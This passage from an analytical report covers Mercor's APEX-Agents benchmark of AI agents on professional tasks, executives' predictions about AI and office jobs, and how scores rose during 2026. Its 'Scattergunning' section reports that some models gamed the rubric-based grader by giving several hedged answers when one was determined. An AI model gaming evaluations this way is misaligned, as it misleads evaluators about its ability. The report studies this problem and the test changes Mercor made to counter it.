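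TechInformed found support for this in Mercor's earlier APEX benchmark, which gave models no tools and no file system to search. The best model scored 67% on that test in December 2025 and 24% on APEX-Agents a month later. TechInformed thought the gap helped explain why companies' trials of agents often stall after a good demonstration. However, the two benchmarks have different tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much having to search lowered the scores. A better test would give agents the same APEX-Agents tasks twice, once with the whole project and once with only the files they need, but Vidgen and colleagues do not report one.

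The APEX-Agents tool-call records offer some indirect evidence that agents did better when they looked around more carefully. Listing the files in a folder made up 16.7% of tool calls in successful runs and 12.3% in failed ones. But the researchers warned that this comparison doesn't account for the difficulty of the tasks. File listing may have made up a larger share of calls in successful runs simply because easier tasks needed fewer other calls.

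The same records give less support to the idea that agents got lost among chats and emails. None of the ten tools that agents used most was for mail or chat. The tenth, a tool for reading images, was used about 37,000 times in 30,720 runs, so agents can't have used any single mail or chat tool much more than once per run on average. They read spreadsheet tabs about four times per run. It seems more likely that the tasks seldom required the messages than that the agents neglected them, because in September 2026 Mercor used the mail application to make some tasks harder. In January, agents probably had more difficulty choosing among an average of 166 files than moving between applications.

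Other researchers have since found similar weaknesses. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) tested agents on tasks that draw on many files. One task was to prepare a strategy presentation from audio transcripts, survey results, customer records and other material from a two-day company retreat. The researchers sorted the errors into five types. In the two types that accounted for most errors, agents left out essential information or made mistakes in combining what they had found, for example when sorting or adding up figures. Better search would help with the omissions but not with the mistakes in combining information.

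In *OfficePrism* (2026), the best system, the Chinese model Kimi K3 with added search tools, failed 101 of 420 tasks. Wrong values, missing items and extra items made up nearly three quarters of the answer-related causes of failure, while formatting problems made up only 4%. Typically, the agent chose the wrong one of two records with similar names or searched with a slightly wrong filter. Each task stayed within a single business function, so agents made these mistakes even when the information was not spread across a company. They seem to struggle mainly with picking the right item from several that look right, and scattering the information gives them more chances to pick the wrong one.

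Foody's explanation is therefore partly right, but it is less reassuring for office workers than the coverage implied. If an agent could do the valuation but couldn't find the latest accounts, better search tools or tidier files might fix many of the failures without any advance in financial reasoning, and a company that wanted to use agents could start by organizing its files.

### Agents with a person checking

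TechInformed drew a more practical conclusion from the score than Geo.tv or Quinn. It advised companies to use agents for "bounded, reviewable slices of work", in which the agent drafts, collects or calculates and a person checks the result. On this view, agents could help with an analyst's work but were not ready to take over the whole workflow.

How much help she would have got depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ minutes, checking the agent's answer takes $r$ minutes, and the answer is right with probability $p$. If she has to start again whenever it is wrong, the task takes her an average of $r + (1-p)T$ minutes with the agent. That is less than $T$ only if

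$$r < pT.$$

Experts needed an average of 82 minutes per task in Mercor's check, and the agent's pass rate is 24%. At those figures, a professional who gives the agent a task saves time only if she can check its answer in less than about 20 minutes. This assumes that she notices every mistake and can't use any part of a failed answer. If half-right drafts save her some work, she can spend longer checking and still save time. If she sometimes misses an error, the agent may do her more harm than good.

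By this estimate, an employer who gave agents the January tasks at random would have gained little, even with a person checking every answer. That strengthens the press's case, because a firm could not easily have used these agents to do the same work with fewer people. But a firm would not choose tasks at random. If it could identify the kinds of task that agents passed on every attempt, it could have saved much more time on those.

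Workers who choose for themselves what to give to AI seem to save time overall. Urwin cites a study by Workday, which sells personnel software, in which 85% of participants saved up to seven hours a week with AI. Checking and correcting the output used up 37% of the time saved. Users still kept nearly two thirds of the saving, though Urwin presents the lost time as a reason for disappointment.

Urwin also quotes a different defence of office jobs from the AI consultant Andreas Welsch, who said that "roles are more than collections of tasks". Agents can do individual tasks, he argued, but a person still has to fit the work together, make trade-offs and take responsibility for the decisions. If Welsch is right, the jobs would be safe even from an agent that passed every task, so his defence, unlike the one based on the failures in January, would still hold if models improved. Brandom assumed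 the opposite when he wrote that a model that could reliably answer the benchmark's legal questions could replace many lawyers.

Mercor's *AI impact on jobs* describes a high score as evidence that a model completed a task, not that anyone has replaced a professional. An agent's failure at a task likewise doesn't show that the job is safe, because employers may cut jobs after automating other parts of the work.

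### Whether the failures explain the slow change in offices

Brandom used the results to explain why AI had not yet had much effect on white-collar work. This is a convincing explanation of why companies had not handed whole jobs to agents. The best models of January 2026 could not be trusted to work alone on tasks like these, and earlier models were worse.

It is less convincing as an explanation of why AI had so little effect of any kind, since people can get a lot of use from a tool they have to supervise. Urwin mentions other obstacles. Companies' data may be out of date or wrong, and an agent that acts on one wrong entry can cause a string of further errors. Managers may not know which tasks to delegate, or may expect too much. Some employees resist the technology, and a survey of 21,000 people in 21 countries by Google and the polling company Ipsos found that Americans were the least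 excited about AI.

Later evidence also suggests that low scores were only part of the reason. In October 2026, after scores on professional benchmarks had risen steeply, Barton still saw little or no contribution from AI to American productivity growth. If poor performance on such tasks had been the main obstacle, that contribution would probably have started to grow by then. The productivity figures may lag, but whatever delayed the effect in October could also have delayed it in January.

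### "Not ready now" and "not soon"

The January results support the claim that agents were not ready to do these professionals' work on their own. The 24% score would be higher after allowing for the difficulty of the tasks, the clumsy tools and the strict pass mark, but probably not high enough for a law firm to send out an agent's work without reading it.

A single measurement cannot show how fast agents are improving, so it does not establish Geo.tv's claim that a full takeover was not near. The only evidence of pace in the January coverage was Foody's comparison of the models with an intern, which weighed against that claim because he used it to stress how quickly they were improving. Geo.tv presented the "unreliable intern" as a finding of the study, but it appears in neither the paper nor Mercor's announcement.

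TechCrunch was more careful. Brandom reminded readers that AI developers have often overtaken hard benchmarks. Urwin called the benchmark only a snapshot, but he gave one reason to expect slower progress, writing that language models merely predict the next word and might soon reach a mathematical ceiling. Any such ceiling was well above the level of January's agents, since Mercor later listed Google and Anthropic models with scores above 70%.

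A low score on a new benchmark is a particularly poor guide to the future, because designers usually want tasks that the best current models fail. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported almost the same failure rate on a different benchmark, from the University of California, Berkeley. Yiyou Sun, one of its creators, said the team had built it to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Agents may have improved in the six months between the two similar headlines, but measuring their progress requires comparing scores on the same test.

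The January results were most useful as evidence against claims about what AI could already do. TechInformed compared them with Elon Musk's remark on a podcast that AI could do "probably half or more of those jobs right now". Musk was talking about white-collar jobs in general, many of them more routine than corporate law, so results from three professions can't disprove his claim, but they make it look doubtful. Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, passed only 15.2% of the tasks. The results could not disprove the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030. Urwin reported that prediction alongside the low scores and thought it might well come true.

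## What Nadella and other executives predicted

On 22 January 2026, TechCrunch reported that Nadella had predicted "nearly two years" earlier that AI would replace knowledge work, which would put the prediction in early 2024. Three days later, Geo.tv wrote that a "tech giant" had predicted AI would soon start taking over office workforces. This claim is stronger because it refers to workers instead of work and adds a rough timeframe. Nadella's known statements don't match either version.

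### What Nadella said in early 2024

Nadella talked about AI and jobs several times in January and February 2024. On 15 January, at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, somebody asked him about fears that AI would kill jobs. According to Kahn (2024), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is an AI winner*, Nadella answered that rich countries suffered from slow productivity growth, and that Microsoft's AI assistants would speed it up and help workers win raises. He mentioned a British police officer who couldn't write code but had built an app for his team with Microsoft's software. If police officers can do some of a programmer's work, Nadella argued, their pay should move closer to a programmer's. Kahn, who was there, objected that the average programmer's pay would probably fall. AI Insights' *Microsoft's AI Revolution* quotes another remark from the event: "There will be jobs, the question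 is the shape of these jobs."

The next day, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, Nadella compared AI with the personal computer and predicted that it would fundamentally change how people work, according to the Forum's transcript. He said cloud computing had taken 10 or 15 years to spread around the world and AI might take five or less. He was forecasting how quickly people would adopt the technology, and didn't say that companies would then need fewer office workers.

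In February Nadella told the Indian channel CNBC-TV18 that AI would probably displace some jobs and create others, as Business Today's *AI to create new jobs & enable faster learning* (2024) reported. In an interview that AchiverAI quotes, he also expected new jobs and new skills, but with "overall displacement in the labour market".

Nadella therefore accepted in early 2024 that some people would lose their jobs because of AI. But none of these remarks is a prediction that AI would replace knowledge work. No other statement found from those months fits TechCrunch's description, so it is unclear what TechCrunch was referring to.

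### Knowledge work and knowledge workers

The closest match is Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Satya Nadella*, from 19 February 2025, eleven months before TechCrunch's article. Patel asked Nadella whether AI would ever automate all the cognitive labour that people do on computers. Nadella objected that cognitive labour changes over time. "The knowledge work of today could probably be automated," he said, but he warned against conflating knowledge work with the knowledge worker.

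He explained the difference with his own email. He now sorts through a full inbox himself, but an agent could do that and give him three drafts to review. Reviewing them is also cognitive labour, at a higher level than sorting. Patel asked whether AI would eventually do that as well. Nadella replied that it might, but that by then "there will be a third thing" for the person to do. Earlier in the interview he had said that such work might involve managing a huge number of agents for each worker. The agents would report problems and ask for instructions, so people would need a new kind of inbox to manage them.

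Nadella gave no date for any of this, and he expected companies to change slowly. He gave the example of how a multinational made forecasts before email and spreadsheets. Offices faxed each other, somebody collected the numbers in a memo, and the forecast arrived perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email made this faster because people changed the whole process around them. He thought workers in sales, finance and other departments would also have to find new ways of working with AI, and that this was "going to take time". TechCrunch attributed the slow change in offices to what agents couldn't do, but on Nadella's account, even capable agents would have had little effect until companies reorganised their work.

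The email example works better for a chief executive, who isn't paid to sort email, than for an assistant who is. The assistant keeps her job only if the company gives her some of the new work, and reviewing three drafts may take fewer people than reading a whole inbox. The same difference exists between a law firm's partners and its first-year associates. Nadella gave a reason to think some work would always be left for people, but he didn't show there would be enough for everyone who now has an office job.

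Patel pressed this point with a comparison to horses. They are still useful where cars can't go, he said, but nobody employs millions of them any more. Nadella answered that people had valued this narrow kind of cognitive labour for only about 200 years. If machines took over discovering new materials, for example, people could still do everything else they are capable of. This is a better answer to worries about human purpose than to worries about employment. Horses could still do everything they had done before the car arrived, but the demand for their work disappeared.

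Nadella said a democracy couldn't stay stable if owners of capital earned a return and workers didn't, so society would have to value other kinds of work. He said some highly paid work might become a commodity, while work such as physical therapy might gain in value. This should give bankers and lawyers little reassurance, since their own work could lose most of its market value even if society valued labour more highly overall.

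Nadella also thought the law would keep people involved, because somebody has to be liable for what an AI system does. He said no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse. Liability gives a firm a strong reason to keep the partner who signs off on the work. But she already signs off on the work of several associates and might be able to do the same for a larger number of agents.

### How the distinction got lost

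In March 2025 a headline on the financial news site Benzinga reduced Nadella's distinction to the word "replace". The Indian news site india.com used the same verb on 3 March in *Satya Nadella makes BIG statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its headline had him saying that AI agents "will replace" something, without naming what. The article itself was more accurate. It began by distinguishing knowledge work from knowledge workers, and described AI as taking over repetitive tasks so that employees could focus on the bigger picture.

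Nadella's position changed little over the following year. In May 2025 Semafor reported that he saw AI as a new way for people to do the same kind of knowledge work. On 20 January 2026, two days before TechCrunch's article, he returned to Davos to talk with Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he imagines someone in the early 1980s, when companies had typing pools, being told that four billion people would start typing every morning. The idea would have seemed absurd, but computers made typing part of a new class of work, and he expected AI to do something similar. He also said that software developers still had a lot of control, even though agents could now take on entire projects.

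The comparison is less comforting than he made it sound. Typing spread to almost every office job, but the typing pools closed. The change benefited people who could move into the new kinds of work, but often not those who had only been paid to type.

Fink asked Nadella whether the economic surplus from AI would mean fewer workers, and how AI would spread around the world. Nadella answered the second question. He said that AI had to improve things like health, education and business, or the public would stop letting the industry use scarce energy for it. Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet is a challenge to the Fortune 500*, reported that in the same talk he advised business leaders to redesign workflows along with the technology. Angelo also cited a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56% said their companies had got nothing out of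 AI so far. Slow reorganisation could explain that result, but so could agents that weren't good enough.

Nadella was blunter on the OMR Podcast a few weeks later. "I'm not saying there is not going to be displacement," he said, and he advised workers to protect themselves by learning the new tools and changing what they do. On 3 March, *Satya Nadella Says AI Will Displace Workers* (Haider, 2026) reported this as a warning that displacement was imminent. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI is coming for your job* did the same, but Nadella gives no date for it in the remarks they quote. He had already accepted two years earlier that there would be displacement, so his tone had changed more than his opinion.

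### Amodei's prediction and his revisions

Other executives did predict that AI would replace office workers, and some gave deadlines. The best known is Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. The last three are close to the professions Mercor later tested.

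Axios described how Amodei and others expected AI to replace office workers. AI models would match or beat people at more and more tasks. Once employers saw how much they could save, they would stop creating jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace existing staff with agents. Anthropic's data at the time showed that people mostly used AI to help with their work, but Amodei expected companies to shift towards having AI do the work, perhaps within a couple of years.

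Critics accused him of hyping his own product, and he had spent the day of the interview promoting Anthropic's new models. But he also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue each time someone used a model, which he pointed out was against his own financial interest. His motives don't settle whether he was right. The same applies to Nadella, whose company sells software to office workers and so benefits if there are still many of them.

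Amodei has since restated the prediction several times, in different forms. At Davos in January 2026, he said that software engineers were six to 12 months from being obsolete, according to Shontell (2026), in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout will be*. "Obsolete" is Shontell's paraphrase, so Amodei may have said something narrower about writing code. In an essay the same month, "The Adolescence of Technology", he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He warned that it would displace less skilled work first, then more skilled work, and might create a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no job.

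By May, Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an Anthropic event in New York, he said that when AI automates 90% of a job, people would concentrate on the remaining 10%, which would expand to fill their time, and they would become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

The figure of ten comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Amodei mentioned. If a share $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes

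$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast. With $p = 0.9$ and an automated part that takes no human time at all, the result is 10. If people still need a fifth of the old time to direct and check the automated part, so that $s = 5$, it falls to about 3.6. Time spent on checking therefore takes away much of the gain.

Whether a tenfold gain costs jobs depends on how much more of the service people buy when it gets cheaper. Amodei appealed here to the Jevons paradox, named after the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. If lawyers become ten times as productive, legal advice gets cheaper and more people pay for it. Suppose the price falls in proportion to the labour needed, and that each 1% cut in price raises the quantity sold by about $\varepsilon$%. The number of lawyers then changes by a factor of

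$$10^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the number of jobs stays the same. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$ it roughly triples, and with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it falls by about two thirds. The Jevons paradox does not guarantee that $\varepsilon$ is above 1 for legal advice or consulting, and Amodei gave no estimate of $\varepsilon$ in the remarks Lichtenberg reported.

The calculation also ignores that new clients may take years to appear and workers may take years to retrain. Amodei warned in the same conversation that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". The calculation doesn't show who would get the new work either. Lichtenberg pointed out that senior lawyers could gain from a larger market while first-year associates lost the document review that used to keep them busy. Amodei's original prediction was about entry-level jobs, so he could still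 be right even if the total number of lawyers holds up.

Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei's tone was milder either because new evidence had changed his mind or because the bleak message had become too damaging to Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. In June, however, Amodei returned to the bleaker view. He said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He most likely thought both outcomes were possible and stressed different ones on different occasions.

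Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, publicly disagreed with Amodei. He wrote in July that AI had not significantly affected the American labour market so far. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why…* that McCrory didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment over the next year. He thought AI's abilities were too uneven to replace whole jobs and that people still had to direct it and catch its errors. But he agreed with Amodei that young workers in the most exposed occupations were the most vulnerable. He also left open the possibility of much larger effects if AI began to automate innovation itself.

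### Suleyman, Zuckerberg and the mood at Davos

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set the shortest deadline for office work in general. In February 2026 he predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff as examples, and said that AI would fully automate most of their tasks within 12 to 18 months. Windows Central introduced the quotation as a claim that AI would automate most or all white-collar jobs, although Suleyman had spoken of tasks.

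This was the same mistake that the headline writers had made with Nadella, but it matters more here because Suleyman gave a date. If agents could do most of a lawyer's tasks by August 2027, he would be right even if law firms employed as many lawyers as before. But "fully automated" could also mean that firms have handed the tasks over to agents. In that case, his prediction also requires firms to reorganise within 18 months, and Nadella expected reorganisation to be slow. Suleyman made his prediction after the TechCrunch article came out, so it can't be the one the article referred to.

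Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a narrower prediction in January 2025. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that, probably within the year, Meta and other companies would have an AI that could act as a mid-level engineer who writes code. Axios presented this as a claim that mid-level coders would soon be unnecessary, perhaps in 2025, but Zuckerberg thought such AI would reduce the need for human programmers only eventually. By January 2026, Amodei and an unnamed executive at a large technology company were telling Shontell that many engineers had stopped writing code. Their accounts fit what Zuckerberg said about AI's ability to write code, but they don't show that AI could do everything a mid-level engineer does, since engineers also decide what to build and fix what goes wrong.

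Executives at Davos disagreed widely about what would follow. The unnamed executive thought AI would take over nearly every job, one after another. The head of an Asian technology company expected steep job losses over the next few years, then a steep recovery. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, thought the worry was greatly exaggerated. Bill McDermott, who runs the software company ServiceNow, had promised not to lay anyone off. He said that when agents took over functions in his IT department, its staff either became the agents' managers or moved to other roles. Nadella had described something similar to Patel. But a growing company that has promised to keep everyone can find new work for its staff more easily than one that wants to cut costs.

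### Which claims the January score could contradict

The table lists the main predictions in order, with their deadlines counted from the date of each statement.

| Who | When | What the claim was | Deadline | Passed by 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | January 2025 | Tasks: AI able to write code like a mid-level engineer | "Probably in 2025" | Yes |
| Nadella | 19 February 2025 | Tasks: today's knowledge work "could probably be automated" | None | No deadline |
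| Amodei | 28 May 2025 | Jobs and unemployment: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Only the earliest date |
| Amodei, as Shontell paraphrased him | January 2026 | Jobs: software engineers obsolete | July 2026 to January 2027 | Only the earliest date |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Tasks: most professional tasks fully automated | February to August 2027 | No |
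| Nadella | Reported 3 March 2026 | Jobs: some displacement | None | No deadline |
| McCrory | July 2026 | Unemployment: not noticeably higher because of AI | July 2027 | No |

A test score from January 2026 can contradict only claims about what agents could do by then on similar work, and hardly any of these predictions were claims of that kind. Zuckerberg's was the only one whose deadline had passed when Mercor published its results, and it was about programming, which isn't one of the three professions in APEX-Agents.

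Nadella's remark was probably a prediction without a date, since Patel had asked him what AI would eventually be able to do and he had already said that companies would need time to change. Such a prediction is compatible with a score of 24%, and would have been with 5%. The score would count against the remark if he had meant that the AI of February 2025 could already do the knowledge work of the time. Geo.tv's version, in which AI would soon take over office workforces, is easier to test against the state of AI in January 2026, but Nadella didn't say that.

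The January score is indirect evidence about Amodei's prediction for entry-level jobs. He expected employers to replace junior staff once AI could match people at their tasks. The agents failed three quarters of Mercor's tasks in finance, law and consulting, so they probably hadn't reached that point, even allowing for the tasks' difficulty. This made mass replacement by May 2026, the earliest date in his range, look unlikely. The score was much weaker evidence about May 2030, because the technology still had more than four years to improve.

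Of these predictions, Suleyman's is the one that scores like Mercor's can best test. The January results came out before he spoke, so they serve only as a baseline for later scores. If agents still failed most such tasks in August 2027, he would have been wrong. High scores by then would support his view of what AI can do, but they wouldn't show whether firms had let it take over the tasks.

Nadella believes that new, higher-level work will appear as AI automates each layer of existing work. No benchmark score could disprove this, because an agent that passed all 480 of Mercor's tasks would only be automating some of today's knowledge work, which he already expected. Evidence against him would have to come from employment, for example if firms gave such tasks to agents and then had no other work for the people who used to do them.

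## How far scores have risen since January 2026

Foody accepted that agents failed most of the January tasks, but he thought how fast they were improving mattered more. He compared them to an intern who was right a quarter of the time, up from 5 or 10% a year earlier. In his February interview about consultants, which Briefly summarised, he expected success rates closer to 50% by the end of 2026.

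The starting point of that trend is hard to check. APEX-Agents didn't exist in early 2025, and Vidgen and colleagues published no scores for models from that period. The oldest commercial model in their table, Grok 4 from July 2025, passed 15.2% of the tasks. Foody may have had unpublished results, or he may have been giving a rough impression. The scores since January are much better documented.

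### The scores in date order

The first jump came about two weeks after the launch, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. It passed 29.8% of the tasks, up from Opus 4.5's 18.4% in January. Foody told TechCrunch that "jumping from 18.4% to 29.8% in a few months is insane". TechCrunch had concluded in January that lawyers were safe for the time being. In its follow-up, *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all* (2026), it wrote that lawyers still needn't fear being replaced the next week but should be "a lot less confident than they were last month".

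Some sources, such as Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter, instead give Opus 4.6 a score of 33.0%. That figure comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the January test. It differs from Mercor's by only three points, which suggests that Mercor's leaderboard was roughly right.

The table shows the best scores over time on Mercor's leaderboard, along with two other strong results from the spring and early summer. Version 1.0 is the January test, and version 1.1 is the September revision.

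| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Version | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 1.0 | 24.0% |
| Early February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1.0 | 29.8% |
| Spring | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 1.0 | 49.6% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.0 | 42.5% |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1.0 | 45.0% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.0 | 43.5% |
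| 8 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.1 | 68.6% |
| Late September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1.1 | 75.5% |
| By 23 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1.1 | 82.4% |
| Mid-November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1.1 | 84.2% |

Gemini 4 Carbon still led when Mercor's list stood as of 22 November, ahead of Argon and of Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at 80.1%.

The 84.2% is almost certainly a Pass@1 score like the others, although Mercor's leaderboard page names the mean score as its main ranking measure. In October, Mercor's newsletter page listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% under the label Pass@1, and Argon has the same score in the November list that Carbon leads. Mean scores were also higher than the figures in these lists. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* reports a mean score of 88.9% in law for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whereas the best law result on the leaderboard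 in November was 76.7%. The January and November figures therefore almost certainly use the same measure, but they are hard to compare because the test changed.

Scores on version 1.0 rose with successive models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* reports that Anthropic's Opus models went from 18.3% to 42.5% in about six months, with Opus 4.7 scoring about 34% in between. OpenAI's best score rose from 23.0% with GPT-5.2 to 36.0% with GPT-5.4 and 38.4% with GPT-5.5, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

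The agents also became more efficient. Gemini 3 Flash used about 5.3 million tokens per run in January. Mercor measured 924,000 for Fable 5 in June, though the figure in a later announcement was 1.37 million. By either figure, Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many tasks as Gemini 3 Flash with about a quarter of the tokens or less. It solved eight tasks that no other model had solved, all in law, including questions on family law, corporate tax and securities.

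### Scattergunning

In early July Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by hedging. Bennett and colleagues call this scattergunning and define it as giving several answers when the project's files clearly determine one. It worked because the rubrics checked only whether an answer contained the right information and did not penalize wrong information beside it.

In the task about Kenvue's price-earnings ratio, for example, an agent unsure which set of accounts to use could have reported three ratios, each with its own assumptions, and passed if one was right. Its manager would still not know which number to use. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a banker modelling a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. She usually chooses either the median or the mean rather than handing in a version of each.

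When the files leave a question open and the agent can't ask anyone, hedging may be the most honest response, provided the agent gives both answers and explains the difference. Bennett and colleagues accept this. Some of the January tasks weren't specific enough, so Mercor was partly responsible for making hedging reasonable.

While revising the test, Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that scattergunned. It didn't name them, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was very probably one. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* put that model first with 49.6%. Mercor's later *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* put Opus 5 first with 43.5%, which makes sense only if Gemini's higher score had been removed.

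This makes the gains of spring 2026 look less dramatic. The safest figure for the best model on version 1.0 is 43.5%, because Mercor published it after learning to look for hedging. That is still 19.5 points higher than in January, about six months earlier.

Anthropic's models also seem to have levelled off at about that score. Opus 4.8 scored 42.5% and Opus 5 scored 43.5%. Fable 5 scored 45.0% at first, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports 43.3% after Anthropic re-released the model with an additional safety filter. Scores on the revised test suggest that this happened because many of the remaining tasks had more than one defensible answer, rather than because the models had stopped improving at this kind of work for a few months. On such tasks, an agent that committed to a single answer would often have missed the one its grader accepted, even if its own answer was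 good.

### What Mercor changed in version 1.1

Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times and kept 80 for each profession. In the first two audits, they checked that each task had one correct answer and that the task and its files specified it well enough. In the third, they checked whether the information that settled each doubtful point was somewhere a person could fairly be expected to look.

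Mercor put little of this information in the prompts. Bennett and colleagues argue that working professionals don't spell out every preference, so they placed the missing details in emails, spreadsheets and other documents. An agent that doesn't know whether to use the mean or the median can now search the project's messages for the team's usual practice. The standing instructions tell agents that such information exists and may be in the messages. They also define scattergunning and say that hedged answers score zero.

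A new employee would look for guidance in much the same way, so the revised tasks are clearer and arguably more realistic. They also reward a slightly different skill, which is finding that guidance. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate on a task was 29.7% higher. It could evidently do more of the work than its score showed, but it often failed to look up how its employer wanted the work done.

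Mercor also repaired the tools. Its researchers scanned 26,302 earlier runs for software packages that the agents had tried to use, and installed every package that had come up at least 25 times. They also moved all agents to a simpler working loop, without the "toolbelt" that had taken up so many steps in January. The instructions for *APEX-Agents 1.1* on Harbor Hub, a site for running such tests, limit leaderboard runs to 100 steps, down from 250 in January.

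The remaining tasks don't appear easier, judging by rubric length and the type of output required. According to the dataset description of Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, the rubrics average 3.98 criteria, compared with about 4.06 in January, and 14.2% of the tasks require a file instead of a message, slightly more than before. Agents did worse on file tasks in January, so neither shorter rubrics nor a shift towards short messages can explain the higher scores. The choice of tasks still could, since Bennett and colleagues don't report how the 240 they kept compare in difficulty with the 240 they dropped.

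### The stricter judge

The new judge had to mark a criterion as failed when the agent had hedged on it, without failing the rest of the answer. Mercor chose DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tuned its instructions with an automatic method that tests and combines different wordings. To tune and test the judge, the researchers labelled 1,407 rubric items from 337 runs by hand and set aside 354 of these items for the final check. On those, the judge was more accurate than the average of three independent human graders. People also find scattergunning hard to recognise, because a helpful remark in brackets can look like a second answer.

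The improvement had a price. The false-negative rate, which here means how often the judge fails something it should have passed, rose from 5.3% to 8.0%. Applied to every criterion independently, that would be a serious flaw. A perfect answer to a task with four criteria would pass with probability

$$0.92^4 \approx 0.72,$$

so even a flawless agent would fail more than a quarter of such tasks.

The leaderboard shows that the judge can't be that unreliable in ordinary use. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon passed 95.3% of the consulting tasks, which have 4.34 criteria on average. If the judge's errors were independent, it could have wrongly failed at most about 1% of the criteria that the model met. The hand-labelled sample probably contained many hedged and borderline answers, which are harder to grade. The new judge may have lowered the scores of models that hedge or write loosely, but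 it seems to have had little effect on the best models' scores.

### How much the revision added

Bennett and colleagues write that the clearer tasks raised scores overall, but they don't say by how much. The best way to estimate the increase is to compare the scores of models tested on both versions. Since a model stays the same between tests, any large change in its score must come from changes to the test, including the new judge and software.

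| Model | Tasks | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | All | 43.5% | 67–68% (estimate) | about +24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Law | 40.9% | 67.8% | +26.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | All | 4.7% | 4.4% | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Banking | 57.0% | 11.9% | −45.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Consulting | 55.5% | 19.7% | −35.8 |

Opus 5 passed an estimated 67% or 68% of all tasks on version 1.1. It passed 70.0% of the law tasks and, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026), 66.6% of the banking tasks. Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* lists only the top five models by Pass@1. Opus 5 isn't among them, so it passed at most 68.1% of the consulting tasks, the fifth model's score. Its mean score in consulting was 74.9%, and the top five models' Pass@1 scores were 5 to 11 points below their mean scores, which suggests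 that Opus 5 passed between 64% and 68% of the consulting tasks.

The revision added about 24 points for a strong model that commits to one answer. Fable 5's gain appears slightly smaller. Its law score rose by 26.9 points, but it missed the top five in banking and consulting, which limits its overall rise to about 22 points.

Subtracting 24 points from every new score wouldn't work, because the other two models didn't improve. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that was near the bottom in January, gained nothing. Clearer instructions don't help an agent that can't do the work once it knows what to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell 45 points. The most likely reason is the penalty for hedging, which Bennett and colleagues found lowered some older models' Pass@1 scores by more than 20% even after the warning in the instructions, but this doesn't obviously explain such a large fall. The lower step limit may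 have contributed, because this model averaged 59.4 steps per run in June and must sometimes have needed far more.

Statisticians who track prices face a similar problem when a product disappears from the shops. They link the old series to the new one through an item that has a price in both. With Opus 5 as the link, the rise from 24.0% to 84.2% breaks down like this:

- from Gemini 3 Flash to Opus 5 on version 1.0, 19.5 points
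- from version 1.0 to version 1.1 with Opus 5 unchanged, about 24 points
- from Opus 5 to Gemini 4 Carbon on version 1.1, about 16 or 17 points

By this estimate, better models account for about 36 points of the 60-point rise. The estimate is rough because each score has a margin of error of about four or five points, a different linking model would give a somewhat different split, and a point may be harder to gain on one version than on the other. But only a large error could account for all of the estimated improvement in the models.

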